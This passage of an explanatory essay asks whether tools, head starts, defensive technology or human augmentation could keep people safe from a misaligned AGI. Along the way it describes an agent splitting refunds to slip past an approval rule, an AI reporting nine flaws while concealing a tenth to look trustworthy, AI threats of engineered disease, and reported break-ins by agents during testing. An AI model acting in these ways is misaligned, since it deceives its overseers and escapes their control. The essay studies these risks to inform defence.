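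On three sets of test tasks, Hong and colleagues found that software could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. When the enforceable rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in software eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. Sometimes the agents completed more, perhaps because they learned from refusals what to correct. A misaligned agent could also use refusals to look for a loophole.

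Better models also helped. On one set of tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. A company whose agents can make irreversible payments may still want certain actions to be impossible.

These rules enforce only what is written in them. If refunds above $50 need approval, an agent could still give a customer six $50 refunds without approval unless another rule limits the total. Good rules are also much easier to write for a booking agent, which has a short list of possible actions, than for an agent that can run any command on a computer. Of the 80 sets of safety and security tests that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% didn't state requirements precisely enough for anyone to verify. The few that did were all for agents with limited jobs.

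## Can a head start or greater resources offset an AGI's better use of tools?

Even if a misaligned AGI got past every check and used every tool better than people do, on its first day people would still own nearly all of the world's computers, factories and money. They might also have had months to prepare for it. The argument that tools can't keep people safe therefore depends on the premise that no such lead lasts.

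### Copying whatever the AI would do

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think that a lead in resources could last. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If people form 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then all hundred parties are in the same position. On average, each should end up with 1% of the influence, so people should keep 99%.

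This relies on the assumption in the title, that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. If the AI would do best by buying chip factories, people could buy them too. The influence also has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

The name comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and follow the same strategy as if she were playing second. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so she would always win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works only because both players can make the same moves and an extra move does no harm. It fails in chess, where a player sometimes loses only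 because they have to move. The proof also doesn't show what the best strategy is, which people competing with an AGI would have to find out.

Christiano assumes that people with aligned AI can use an AGI's strategies, which is close to the reverse of the equal-use thesis. If both are true, neither side gets more out of the same resources, so whoever starts with more should keep more.

If people can't copy the AGI, their lead only delays the point at which it overtakes them. Suppose the AGI starts with 1% of resources and people have 99%. If the AGI's resources double every year while people's grow by half, it would overtake them in about 16 years. If people's resources grew by 90% a year, it would take about 90 years. As with Kokotajlo's slightly hotter fire, much depends on the size of the AGI's advantage.

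### Why people might not be able to copy it

Christiano spends much of the post on ways the assumption could fail, and considers the difficulty of aligning AI the most important. If every very capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help people who wanted paperclips but be terrible for everyone else. The assumption therefore describes what people would gain from having aligned AI, and can't show that they would be safe without it.

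A trustworthy tool might not be enough either. If the engineers approve only plans they understand, they can't copy a strategy that is too complicated for them. They could instead tell an aligned AI to gather resources and keep the engineers in control of the result, without requiring it to explain every move. But that AI would be an agent, and they would have to trust it with decisions they couldn't check.

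People are also easier to hurt than an AI because they need food and clean air. An AI that needs neither could threaten them with an engineered disease, though it would have its own weaknesses, such as relying on power stations. An AI might also persuade people to give up their resources or change their goals, since current models can already shift opinions on public policy.

A misaligned AI might gamble more recklessly than people would. If it had only 1% of the world's resources, it might risk a war for a small chance of winning the other 99%, even if the war would probably destroy everything. People could make the same gamble, but they have far more to lose.

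People spend most of what they have on living, so only part of their 99% would go towards competing for influence. If that part were a tenth, they would start with about ten times as much as the AI, rather than 99 times. Some people would also hand resources to a misaligned AI because it looked like a good investment.

A larger share of the world's wealth can make up for some wasteful spending, but it helps much less against the threat of disease or war if the AI needs only one successful attack.

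### When more capability helps the attacker first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to that danger when attackers and defenders both become more capable. It gives the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, so doubling the spending to complete it makes it much more than twice as good. Germany got past France's Maginot Line in 1940 partly because France hadn't extended the fortifications along the Belgian border, and cost was one reason it hadn't.

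They expect a similar pattern when people search for software flaws. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to have to itself is

A × (N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the expected number that only the attacker finds is 0.9. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and reaches zero when both find all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, more searching mostly helps the attacker find flaws the defender missed, but eventually the defender misses almost none.

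The same formula shows what greater resources can buy. In a system with 1,000 flaws, where each flaw takes the same effort to find, the attacker can expect to have one to itself under these conditions:

| Flaws the defender has found | Flaws the attacker must find | Defender's effort compared with attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 250 times |
| 900 | 10 | 90 times |
| 990 | 100 | 9.9 times |
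| 999 | 1,000 | About the same |

A defender who has found half of 1,000 flaws is vulnerable to an attacker with one 250th of its resources. Once the defender has found 999, the attacker has to find all 1,000. Having 99 times an AGI's resources would therefore help people a lot if it let them finish searching for flaws, but little if they stopped halfway.

### A worked case with ten flaws

The chance of at least one successful find matters more than the average if a single break-in could be disastrous. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds a particular flaw that the defender misses with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of this happening at least once is

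1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for both sides make the defender less safe at first and much safer later.

Now suppose the attacker is an AGI that finds 99% of the flaws, while the engineers and their assistants find 95%. The chance that the AGI has a way in is about 40%, but it would be 39% even if the AGI also found only 95%. Nearly all the danger comes from the 5% the engineers missed. If they found 99%, even an attacker that found every flaw would have only about a 10% chance of having a way in. An AGI's better use of tools therefore matters little when the engineers have found nearly all the flaws.

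This is good news only if the number of flaws is small. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one that the defender missed. The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but real software gets new ones with every update, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

Real attackers and defenders may also use similar AI models and so find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the basic pattern remains even after allowing for this overlap or for flaws that get harder to find. Some systems have several layers of protection, so an attacker needs more than one flaw to get in. Others have no flaws to find, but an attacker can still get in by deceiving an employee.

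The most important omission is probably the time between finding a flaw and fixing it on everyone's computer. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working on its own, turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches into working attacks. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. *Open-weight models*, a page from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, summarises a similar result from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

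### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies have begun giving some defenders early access to their best hacking models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It described this early access as a "head start". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May.

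Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was one beneficiary. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that browser makers had realistically hoped only to make attacks very expensive, not to eliminate them. The company now believes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

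Mozilla may be right, but the number of bugs fixed doesn't show how many remain. If defenders have gone from finding 10% of flaws to finding half, and attackers soon do the same, defenders are at the most dangerous point in the ten-flaw example. Anthropic also reports that people can't verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. Extra searching is much less useful while known flaws wait to be fixed.

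OpenAI has used a similar approach. In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that ordinary safeguards had been blocking many defenders' requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later designated Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking abilities. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, given the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune reports that the first testers with full access to those abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

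The Chinese company Z.ai tried a shorter delay with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it planned to wait two weeks before letting the public download the model and give selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but probably not to update software across a country's hospitals.

### How long does the head start last?

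GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor those copies or take them back, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The lag between closed models and open ones therefore roughly measures how long defenders have before criminals can use similar abilities freely.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. One of the longer attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, and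 as well on the network attacks as one released nearly seven months earlier.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company. AISI also warns against using the lag of 4 to 7 months to predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI later estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. For general ability, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on turning flaws into attacks, so the lag depends on which skill a test measures. About half a year is a reasonable estimate for hacking overall. Defenders who get a closed model before its release have somewhat more time than that.

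Whether a half-year head start is enough depends on who is using it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody can safely switch off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who makes this point by contrasting hospitals with criminals who change tactics in a week. It also reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Restricting the best tools to trusted partners can leave everyone else with worse defences, including organisations that turn out to be targets.

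### Keeping a tool from people and from the AI itself

These delays keep a capability from other people, but not from the AI that supplies it. A criminal may have to wait months for something like Astra, but Astra has its own abilities as soon as OpenAI has trained it, before any defender can use them. So when the AGI is itself the tool, the access premise, that the AGI has the tool, is true from the start.

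According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards for Astra aim to stop malicious users and to stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions. Limiting access to approved customers helps only against malicious users. To restrain the model, OpenAI needs secure computers, limited permissions and monitoring. The July break-ins happened during OpenAI's own testing, where customer restrictions were irrelevant.

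Defenders can still get a lead over the AI by preparing before it runs. The engineers could use their older assistants to find and fix flaws in the building's computers before they switch on the new system. If the older assistants have a 95% chance of finding each of ten flaws and the new AI has a 99% chance, the chance that the AI finds a flaw they missed is 40%, as in the worked case. The engineers could reduce that chance by running fewer programs, disconnecting the computers from outside networks, or spending longer on the search.

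Engineers could ask the new AI to find the remaining flaws, since it is the best searcher available. If it is honest, they learn everything it knows and can close every hole it found. If it is misaligned, it could report nine flaws and conceal a tenth for its own use. Fixing the nine would be an improvement, but it would also make the AI look trustworthy. Keeping a tool from criminals requires good security and careful choice of customers, whereas using a tool against the AI that supplies it requires the same trust in that AI as Christiano's assumption.

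### Building defences before anyone needs them

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can mean defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The proposal is a version of differential technological development, the older idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His examples include secure software, better air filtering, vaccines and tools for checking information.

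An attraction of this approach is that its defences work even if nobody knows who the attacker is. A filter that removes viruses from the air works whether they came from a sick passenger, a terrorist or an AGI. People would also benefit from cleaner air and safer software even if no AGI ever attacked. Unlike a plan to give one trusted government control of the most powerful AI, d/acc spreads protection among many people. It would also reduce some of the human weaknesses that make an AI's strategy hard to copy. Drexler's argument from prior preparation depends on technologies like these existing before an AGI does.

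Some attacks may have no affordable defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. The ship can expect two hits with ten missiles and ten interceptors, and twenty hits with a hundred of each.

In this case, growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Software defenders can eventually find every flaw, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think swarms of defensive drones might form one, since drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain.

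Biological attacks could be hard to defend against. An attacker might need only one laboratory, while defenders would need filters in millions of buildings and vaccines for billions of people. Good filters would still save many lives, and they may be worth buying just to reduce the spread of ordinary diseases. But an AGI could choose whichever attack was cheapest to make and most expensive to stop, so excellent software security might only lead it to choose another method.

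Some critics also doubt that a technology can be purely defensive. A country with a good missile shield can attack others with less fear of retaliation, so its rivals may build more missiles or strike before the shield is ready. Whether the shield makes anyone safer depends on both how well it works and how those governments behave.

When every defence is too expensive, people can try to keep attackers from getting the means to attack, for example by checking who orders dangerous DNA. They can also threaten to retaliate. That may deter a government with cities and citizens to protect, but it is less likely to work on an AGI that has copies hidden in several countries and is willing to risk everything.

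## Could augmented humans keep pace with AGI?

Air filters, vaccines and secure software leave the defenders with ordinary human brains. A more radical proposal is to improve the brains.

The most ambitious version of human augmentation would make people as capable as an AGI, giving both sides what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a level playing field. A more modest version would make people clever enough to work out how to build a safe AGI. They would have to do this before anyone built a dangerous one, but they would never have to compete with an AGI.

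Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for the second version in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He thinks building AGI safely requires solving philosophical problems that nobody alive could solve in the few decades available. He therefore wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205 on a scale with a 15-point standard deviation. Only about one person in a trillion would be that far above average by chance, so the world's eight billion people probably include none. No test can measure such a score, so the target is better read as "far more capable than anyone alive".

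### Choosing between embryos

Fertility clinics usually create several embryos for a couple and can read the DNA of each. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents could choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much selecting embryos could raise IQ. They assumed that the predictable part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the group's average, so selecting it would give an average gain of 11.5 IQ points.

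That assumes much better prediction than anyone has now. Benson-Tilsen cites a genetic score that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ between people. Genetic variance among siblings is only about half that among unrelated people, so the scores of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(0.12/2), or 3.7 IQ points.

| Embryos to choose from | Average gain, Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Average gain, 12% score |
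|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 9 points |

The last column is probably still too generous, because scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reports that one company nonetheless offers selection for predicted cognitive ability. It also describes a study of embryo selection against disease, in which choosing among ten embryos usually reduced risk by a very small and highly uncertain amount.

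A much larger gain would need iterated embryo selection, which EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes as several generations of selection in a fraction of the time a childhood takes. Scientists would grow sperm and eggs from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. Benson-Tilsen calculates that ten standard deviations of selection on the score would raise IQ by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, which is less than half of his target of seven. At the same accuracy, reaching seven would take about 21 standard deviations of selection, far outside the range of the people whose DNA went into the score, and nobody knows whether the effects would still add up there.

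Scientists also can't yet do this safely in humans. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. A cell with excellent DNA but the wrong marks won't grow into a healthy child.

Even if they solved this tomorrow, a child conceived in 2027 wouldn't turn 25 until 2052. AI companies expect agents to build their own successors by 2028. That may be far too optimistic, but the companies would have to be wrong by more than twenty years for these children to help. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time. One commenter on his survey, who had left this kind of research to work on AI alignment, thought there wasn't nearly enough time for a single generation.

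Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait. But the editing tools would have to reach an enormous number of brain cells without damaging them, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations.

### How fast can a brain implant go?

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into text, cursor movements or other commands. Surgeons can implant one in an adult, so this route doesn't require waiting for children to grow up.

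The best evidence of everyday use comes from a 45-year-old man with ALS, which had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used a 256-electrode implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. Software worked out the words he was trying to say, and he averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as completely right the first time and corrected another 13%. Most of the rest were nearly right.

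Other implants show a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, an earlier implant reached 78 words a minute but got a quarter of the words wrong. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, claims 40 words a minute for participants who type by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140.

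Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count English as about one bit per character, because readers can partly predict each letter from the ones before it. With five characters to a word, the speeds convert as follows:

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Earlier speech implant, before subtracting errors | 78 | 6.5 |
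| Speech implant in home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, imagined typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 12 |

Fifty-six words a minute is a huge improvement for someone who can't speak, but it would be slower than talking for the engineers who have to judge a new AI. Neuralink makes a stronger claim about cursor control, saying that several participants have exceeded 8 to 10 bits per second, its figure for an ordinary mouse. The man in the study by Card and colleagues reached 2.9. But even Neuralink's figure only brings a paralysed person level with people who use a mouse.

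Zheng and Meister doubt that better implants will help much more, because they believe the limit is how fast people think. One of their examples is a competition in which people study a Rubik's Cube and then solve it blindfolded. In one record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one position among all possible ones takes 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits per second, even though their hands did very little while they studied it.

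Other activities are faster. Their own table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics puts the general limit at under 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. That leaves some room for improvement, but it would hardly matter in a race with an AGI. At 45 bits per second, an engineer could read about 1.3 million characters in eight hours without a break. A home internet connection can deliver that much text to a computer in about a tenth of a second. An AGI would also need time to understand the text, but it could divide the pages among thousands of copies of itself.

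An implant might get around the limit by picking up thoughts before a person finishes forming them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* accepts that predicting a user's words can save time, but points out that the brain also prepares words the person decides not to say. Someone has to choose which words count. If an implant sent an engineer's half-formed approval of a design before she had thought of the objection, it would be faster but would no longer convey her decision.

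Getting knowledge into the brain is harder still. Screens already send information from the internet into people's brains, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new facts to what the person already believes and can do. Scientists don't know how the brain stores any of that. Physical skills pose a further problem. A pianist's skill, for example, depends on her particular hands and on years of correcting her own mistakes.

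Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting brains to each other, since neurons already work with other neurons. But he estimates that a major improvement in problem-solving would need more than a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. The electrodes also tend to kill the neurons around them.

### What happens when the computer does most of the thinking?

Musk has said the purpose of Neuralink is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". In October 2026 the company described a first step toward this. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* says a participant can think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok, an AI from Musk's company xAI, does it on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) says that only one person has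 tested the prototype and that Neuralink hasn't published figures for its speed or reliability.

This could make an enormous difference to a paralysed man's life, but it doesn't make him any better at controlling an AI. He needs only a few words to start the agent, so a faster connection would save him a second or two. He still has to check the agent's work at human reading speed.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis made a more general version of this objection, arguing that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a merged mind would be insignificant and the whole almost indistinguishable from a pure AGI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supports merging, but Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he accepted the same argument and expected direct brain-computer links to keep pace with AGI for only a couple of extra decades.

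Suppose the brain and computer halves of an augmented human start out equally powerful, and the computer half doubles in power every two years while the brain stays the same. After 20 years, the computer half is 1,024 times as powerful as the brain, which provides less than 0.1% of their combined power.

A human brain could supply only a small share of a merged mind's power and still control it, just as a driver decides where a car goes while providing almost none of the force that moves it. But the merged mind would have to keep waiting for the brain to make those decisions, as in the earlier example where five hours of human judgement limited the speed of a whole review. An AGI with the same computer and no brain wouldn't have to wait. The merged mind could keep up if it stopped waiting too, but then the person would no longer be in control.

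Sotala and Yampolskiy think it depends on what people add to the brain. An artificial extension that works on the same principles as the brain could gradually become part of it, and the person might keep roughly the same values. The added part would then be more of the same person, so de Garis's percentages would matter much less. But nobody knows how to build such an extension, and the original neurons would still run at their old speed.

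### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would replace the neurons too. Scientists would copy a brain's structure in enough detail for a computer to run it as a working mind. If the engineers ran at 100 times normal speed, they would have more than eight years to think about the launch decision in the month before it. They could also copy themselves to examine different parts of the design.

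Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising way to enhance people. They suggest that an uploaded research team could do years of safety work before anyone else caught up, though the team would have so much power that everyone would have to trust it completely.

Brain emulation has severe technical requirements. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divides the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model. They expected the scan to need a resolution of a few nanometres in two directions and about 50 in the third. They estimated that a fairly simple model of how neurons fire would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which the largest supercomputers can now manage, and that a detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour would need about 10²².

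Scanning is much further behind. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with around 500 million connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, two million times as many as the fly's.

Even a complete map wouldn't be enough. Benson-Tilsen writes that scientists have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but almost none of the changes that take longer than about five seconds, and thinking depends on these slower changes. Without them, an emulated engineer might react normally to a question but be unable to learn from the answer.

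It is therefore very likely that AGI would come first. Yudkowsky once compared uploading to turning a living bird into a passenger aircraft while keeping it healthy, when it would be easier to learn how flight works and build a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer an opposing analogy, that someone who knows nothing about architecture would find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Progress in AI favours Yudkowsky's side, although developers achieved it by training large networks until they worked, without understanding intelligence very well.

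The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that uploads would fall behind AGIs even if uploads came first, because the human mind evolved for a physical world and not a digital one. He thought uploads would have to become radically unlike humans to compete. They could test changes on copies and restore any copy that went wrong, but brains didn't evolve to be easy to improve.

Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast this with an AGI, which programmers couldn't build without being able to modify it. The contrast is weaker for modern AI, since developers can't easily rewrite a neural network by hand either. But they can train a better one from scratch in months, which nobody can do with a human brain.

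Unlike people, uploads could also be hacked. An attacker who broke into the computer running an upload could replace it with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker, possibly without anyone noticing. An AGI that is good at finding software flaws might therefore defeat an uploaded safety team more easily than a biological one.

Still, uploads don't have to stay ahead of AGI forever to be useful. A lead of a few months could give a team of fast uploads decades of thinking time, which might be enough to solve the problem permanently.

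### Augmentation needs a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to develop augmentation but don't expect it to keep pace with AI. Their website compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology. A cyborg horse might one day keep up with a racing car, but even with a twenty-year head start, nobody could have built one in time to compete with Ford's Model T. They add that if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. This last argument is very close to the equal-use thesis.

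They conclude that augmentation "is no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D". During a halt, augmented people wouldn't have to keep pace with AGI, but they would still have to solve a problem that no one else has solved.

Advocates of merging with AI, such as Musk, hope to avoid that choice by improving people and machines together. Their plan works only if people improve nearly as fast as AI does, and none of the evidence on implants or embryos suggests that they could.

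But a halt would have to last for decades. If researchers took ten years to make iterated embryo selection safe, and the children needed 25 more to grow up and train, governments would have to enforce the halt for 35 years before the new researchers started work. OpenAI's August 2026 pause in part of its training lasted two weeks. An international ban would be a very different kind of agreement, and it would have to survive several changes of government in every country that could build an AGI.

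Benson-Tilsen's proposal makes more sense alongside a halt to AGI development than as an alternative to one. He writes that delaying AGI only helps "if you have an out", and very capable researchers could provide one. Without them, governments might hold AI back for decades and then face the same problem, no better able to solve it. A halt would also give ordinary researchers more time, but Benson-Tilsen's case depends on his belief that they would fail however hard they tried. That belief is difficult to test because nobody can tell how hard the problem is until someone solves it.

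### What would enhanced people want?

Augmentation is appealing partly because it starts with humans, who already care about other people. But one reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey objected that it isn't obvious how to increase a mind's intelligence, whether human or AI, without changing its values.

The danger varies a lot between the methods. A child from a selected embryo would have a normal human brain and a normal childhood, and would be about as likely as other clever people to be kind. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is much riskier. The deep brain structures most involved in what people want contain more varied kinds of cells than the outer layers, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. Researchers in a hurry might reproduce a person's intelligence but only poorly approximate her conscience.

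Competition could change uploads further, even if the first copies were perfect. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the economist Robin Hanson's argument that employers would keep copying good workers who didn't mind being copied or deleted, until most uploads felt that way. Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over so many of their mental skills to software modules that they stopped experiencing anything, and that these people would outcompete everyone who refused.

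Unequal access is a danger with every method. Benson-Tilsen guesses that producing a cell with the right genes by iterated selection could cost very roughly $100,000, which most of the world's parents couldn't pay. Another of his readers was terrified, expecting the technology to concentrate power in a few hands, as people fear AGI will. A government might also restrict the technology to its own scientists, which would give its rivals another reason to race.

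Enhanced people could speed up AI development as well as safety research. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen thinks amplifying human intelligence would lower the risk from AGI, but asks readers for counterarguments because he might be wrong.

Suppose that, without enhancement, AGI would arrive in 40 years and a reliable way to make it safe would take 50. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both from the start, AGI arrives in 20 years and the safety method in 25, which is still too late. If they double only the speed of safety research, the method is ready in 25 years, 15 years before AGI. The outcome depends on which field they work in, and AI companies would probably offer them the highest salaries.

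## Do AI tools for safety research yield more safety than capability?

AI assistants, like enhanced researchers, can speed up both safety research and AGI development, and companies already use the assistants for both. A tool makes people safer on balance only if it improves protection faster than it increases the danger.

Differential technological development, a term Bostrom coined in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The policy can also include slowing the dangerous ones down, because the order in which technologies arrive is what matters. A vaccine will save far more people if it arrives a year before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year after.

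A tool that speeds up safety and capability research equally can still make people less safe. Suppose a dangerous AI is ten years away, and protection against it needs five years of research and then three years for governments to pass and enforce a law. The tool can shorten the research but not the three years that follow.

| What the tool does | Protection ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Margin |
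|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years early |
| Doubles the speed of all research | 5.5 years | 5 years | 6 months late |
| Doubles capability research, quadruples safety research | 4.25 years | 5 years | 9 months early |

Even in the last row, where the tool helps safety research twice as much, people have less time to spare than they had without it.

It is hard to build an AI assistant that helps safety research without also helping capability research. A safety team could ask an engineering assistant why a model deceives its users, and another team could ask the same assistant how to train a larger model for less money. Safety results can also advance capability. A method that stops a model from making things up makes the product safer, but it also makes the product easier to sell, and the revenue pays for more development. Drexler conceded a similar point when he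 wrote that AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

Deciding whether to build a better assistant is different from deciding whether to use one that already exists. Once capability teams have an assistant, a safety team that refuses to use it only falls further behind.

### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants safety work to get much more than its usual share of AI labour. His 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* lists three "security factors" that this labour could strengthen. The first is safety progress, the ability to develop each new level of AI safely. The second is risk evaluation, the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be. The third is capability restraint, the ability to slow down or stop when necessary.

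Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, people who have safe access to capable AI use it to strengthen the security factors, which lets them use the next generation safely. *AI for AI safety* proposes to keep using the safety loop "to either outpace or restrain" the capability loop. Restraint is important because safety research might never outpace unrestrained capability research. An AI that helped governments verify that nobody was cheating on a pause could do more good than one that found a slightly better training method.

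The plan has to work within a limited range of capability, which Carlsmith calls a sweet spot. The AI must be good enough to improve safety a great deal, but not so capable that it could take control despite people's defences. People couldn't safely ask an AI above this range to find safety methods, because they would already need those methods to use it safely. Nobody knows how wide the range is. The faster the capability loop runs, the less time the leading models spend in the range, and the less time the safety loop has to produce results.

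One reader of *AI for AI safety* doubted that it makes sense to separate the level of AI that people can handle safely from the level that developers have reached. The separation would be useful if the two were mostly independent, or if most interventions changed only one of them, but a general AI research assistant changes both.

Another critic doubts that safety research has a feedback loop like the one in capability research. A better training method goes straight into the next model, which then helps find another method. A safety result can also make the next one easier to find, but mainly by letting people trust an AI with work they would otherwise have kept from it, and only after someone decides that the trust is justified.

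Some tools might favour safety more clearly than a research assistant does. The research organisation Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up the development of particular applications. Some would help people understand what is happening and plan for it, such as an assistant that stops a leader from making a catastrophic decision in a fast-moving crisis. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by automating negotiations between AI companies or between countries. A good negotiating tool does little to help anyone train a bigger model, but it could help two companies agree to fight regulation.

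Forethought also wants to automate safety research and improve information security. It argues that safety techniques might keep up with more complex systems if people automate safety research early enough relative to capability research. This timing is difficult because a company that can automate one kind of research can usually automate the other.

### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

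There is now some direct evidence that AI can do useful safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, inventing facts, and seeking power.

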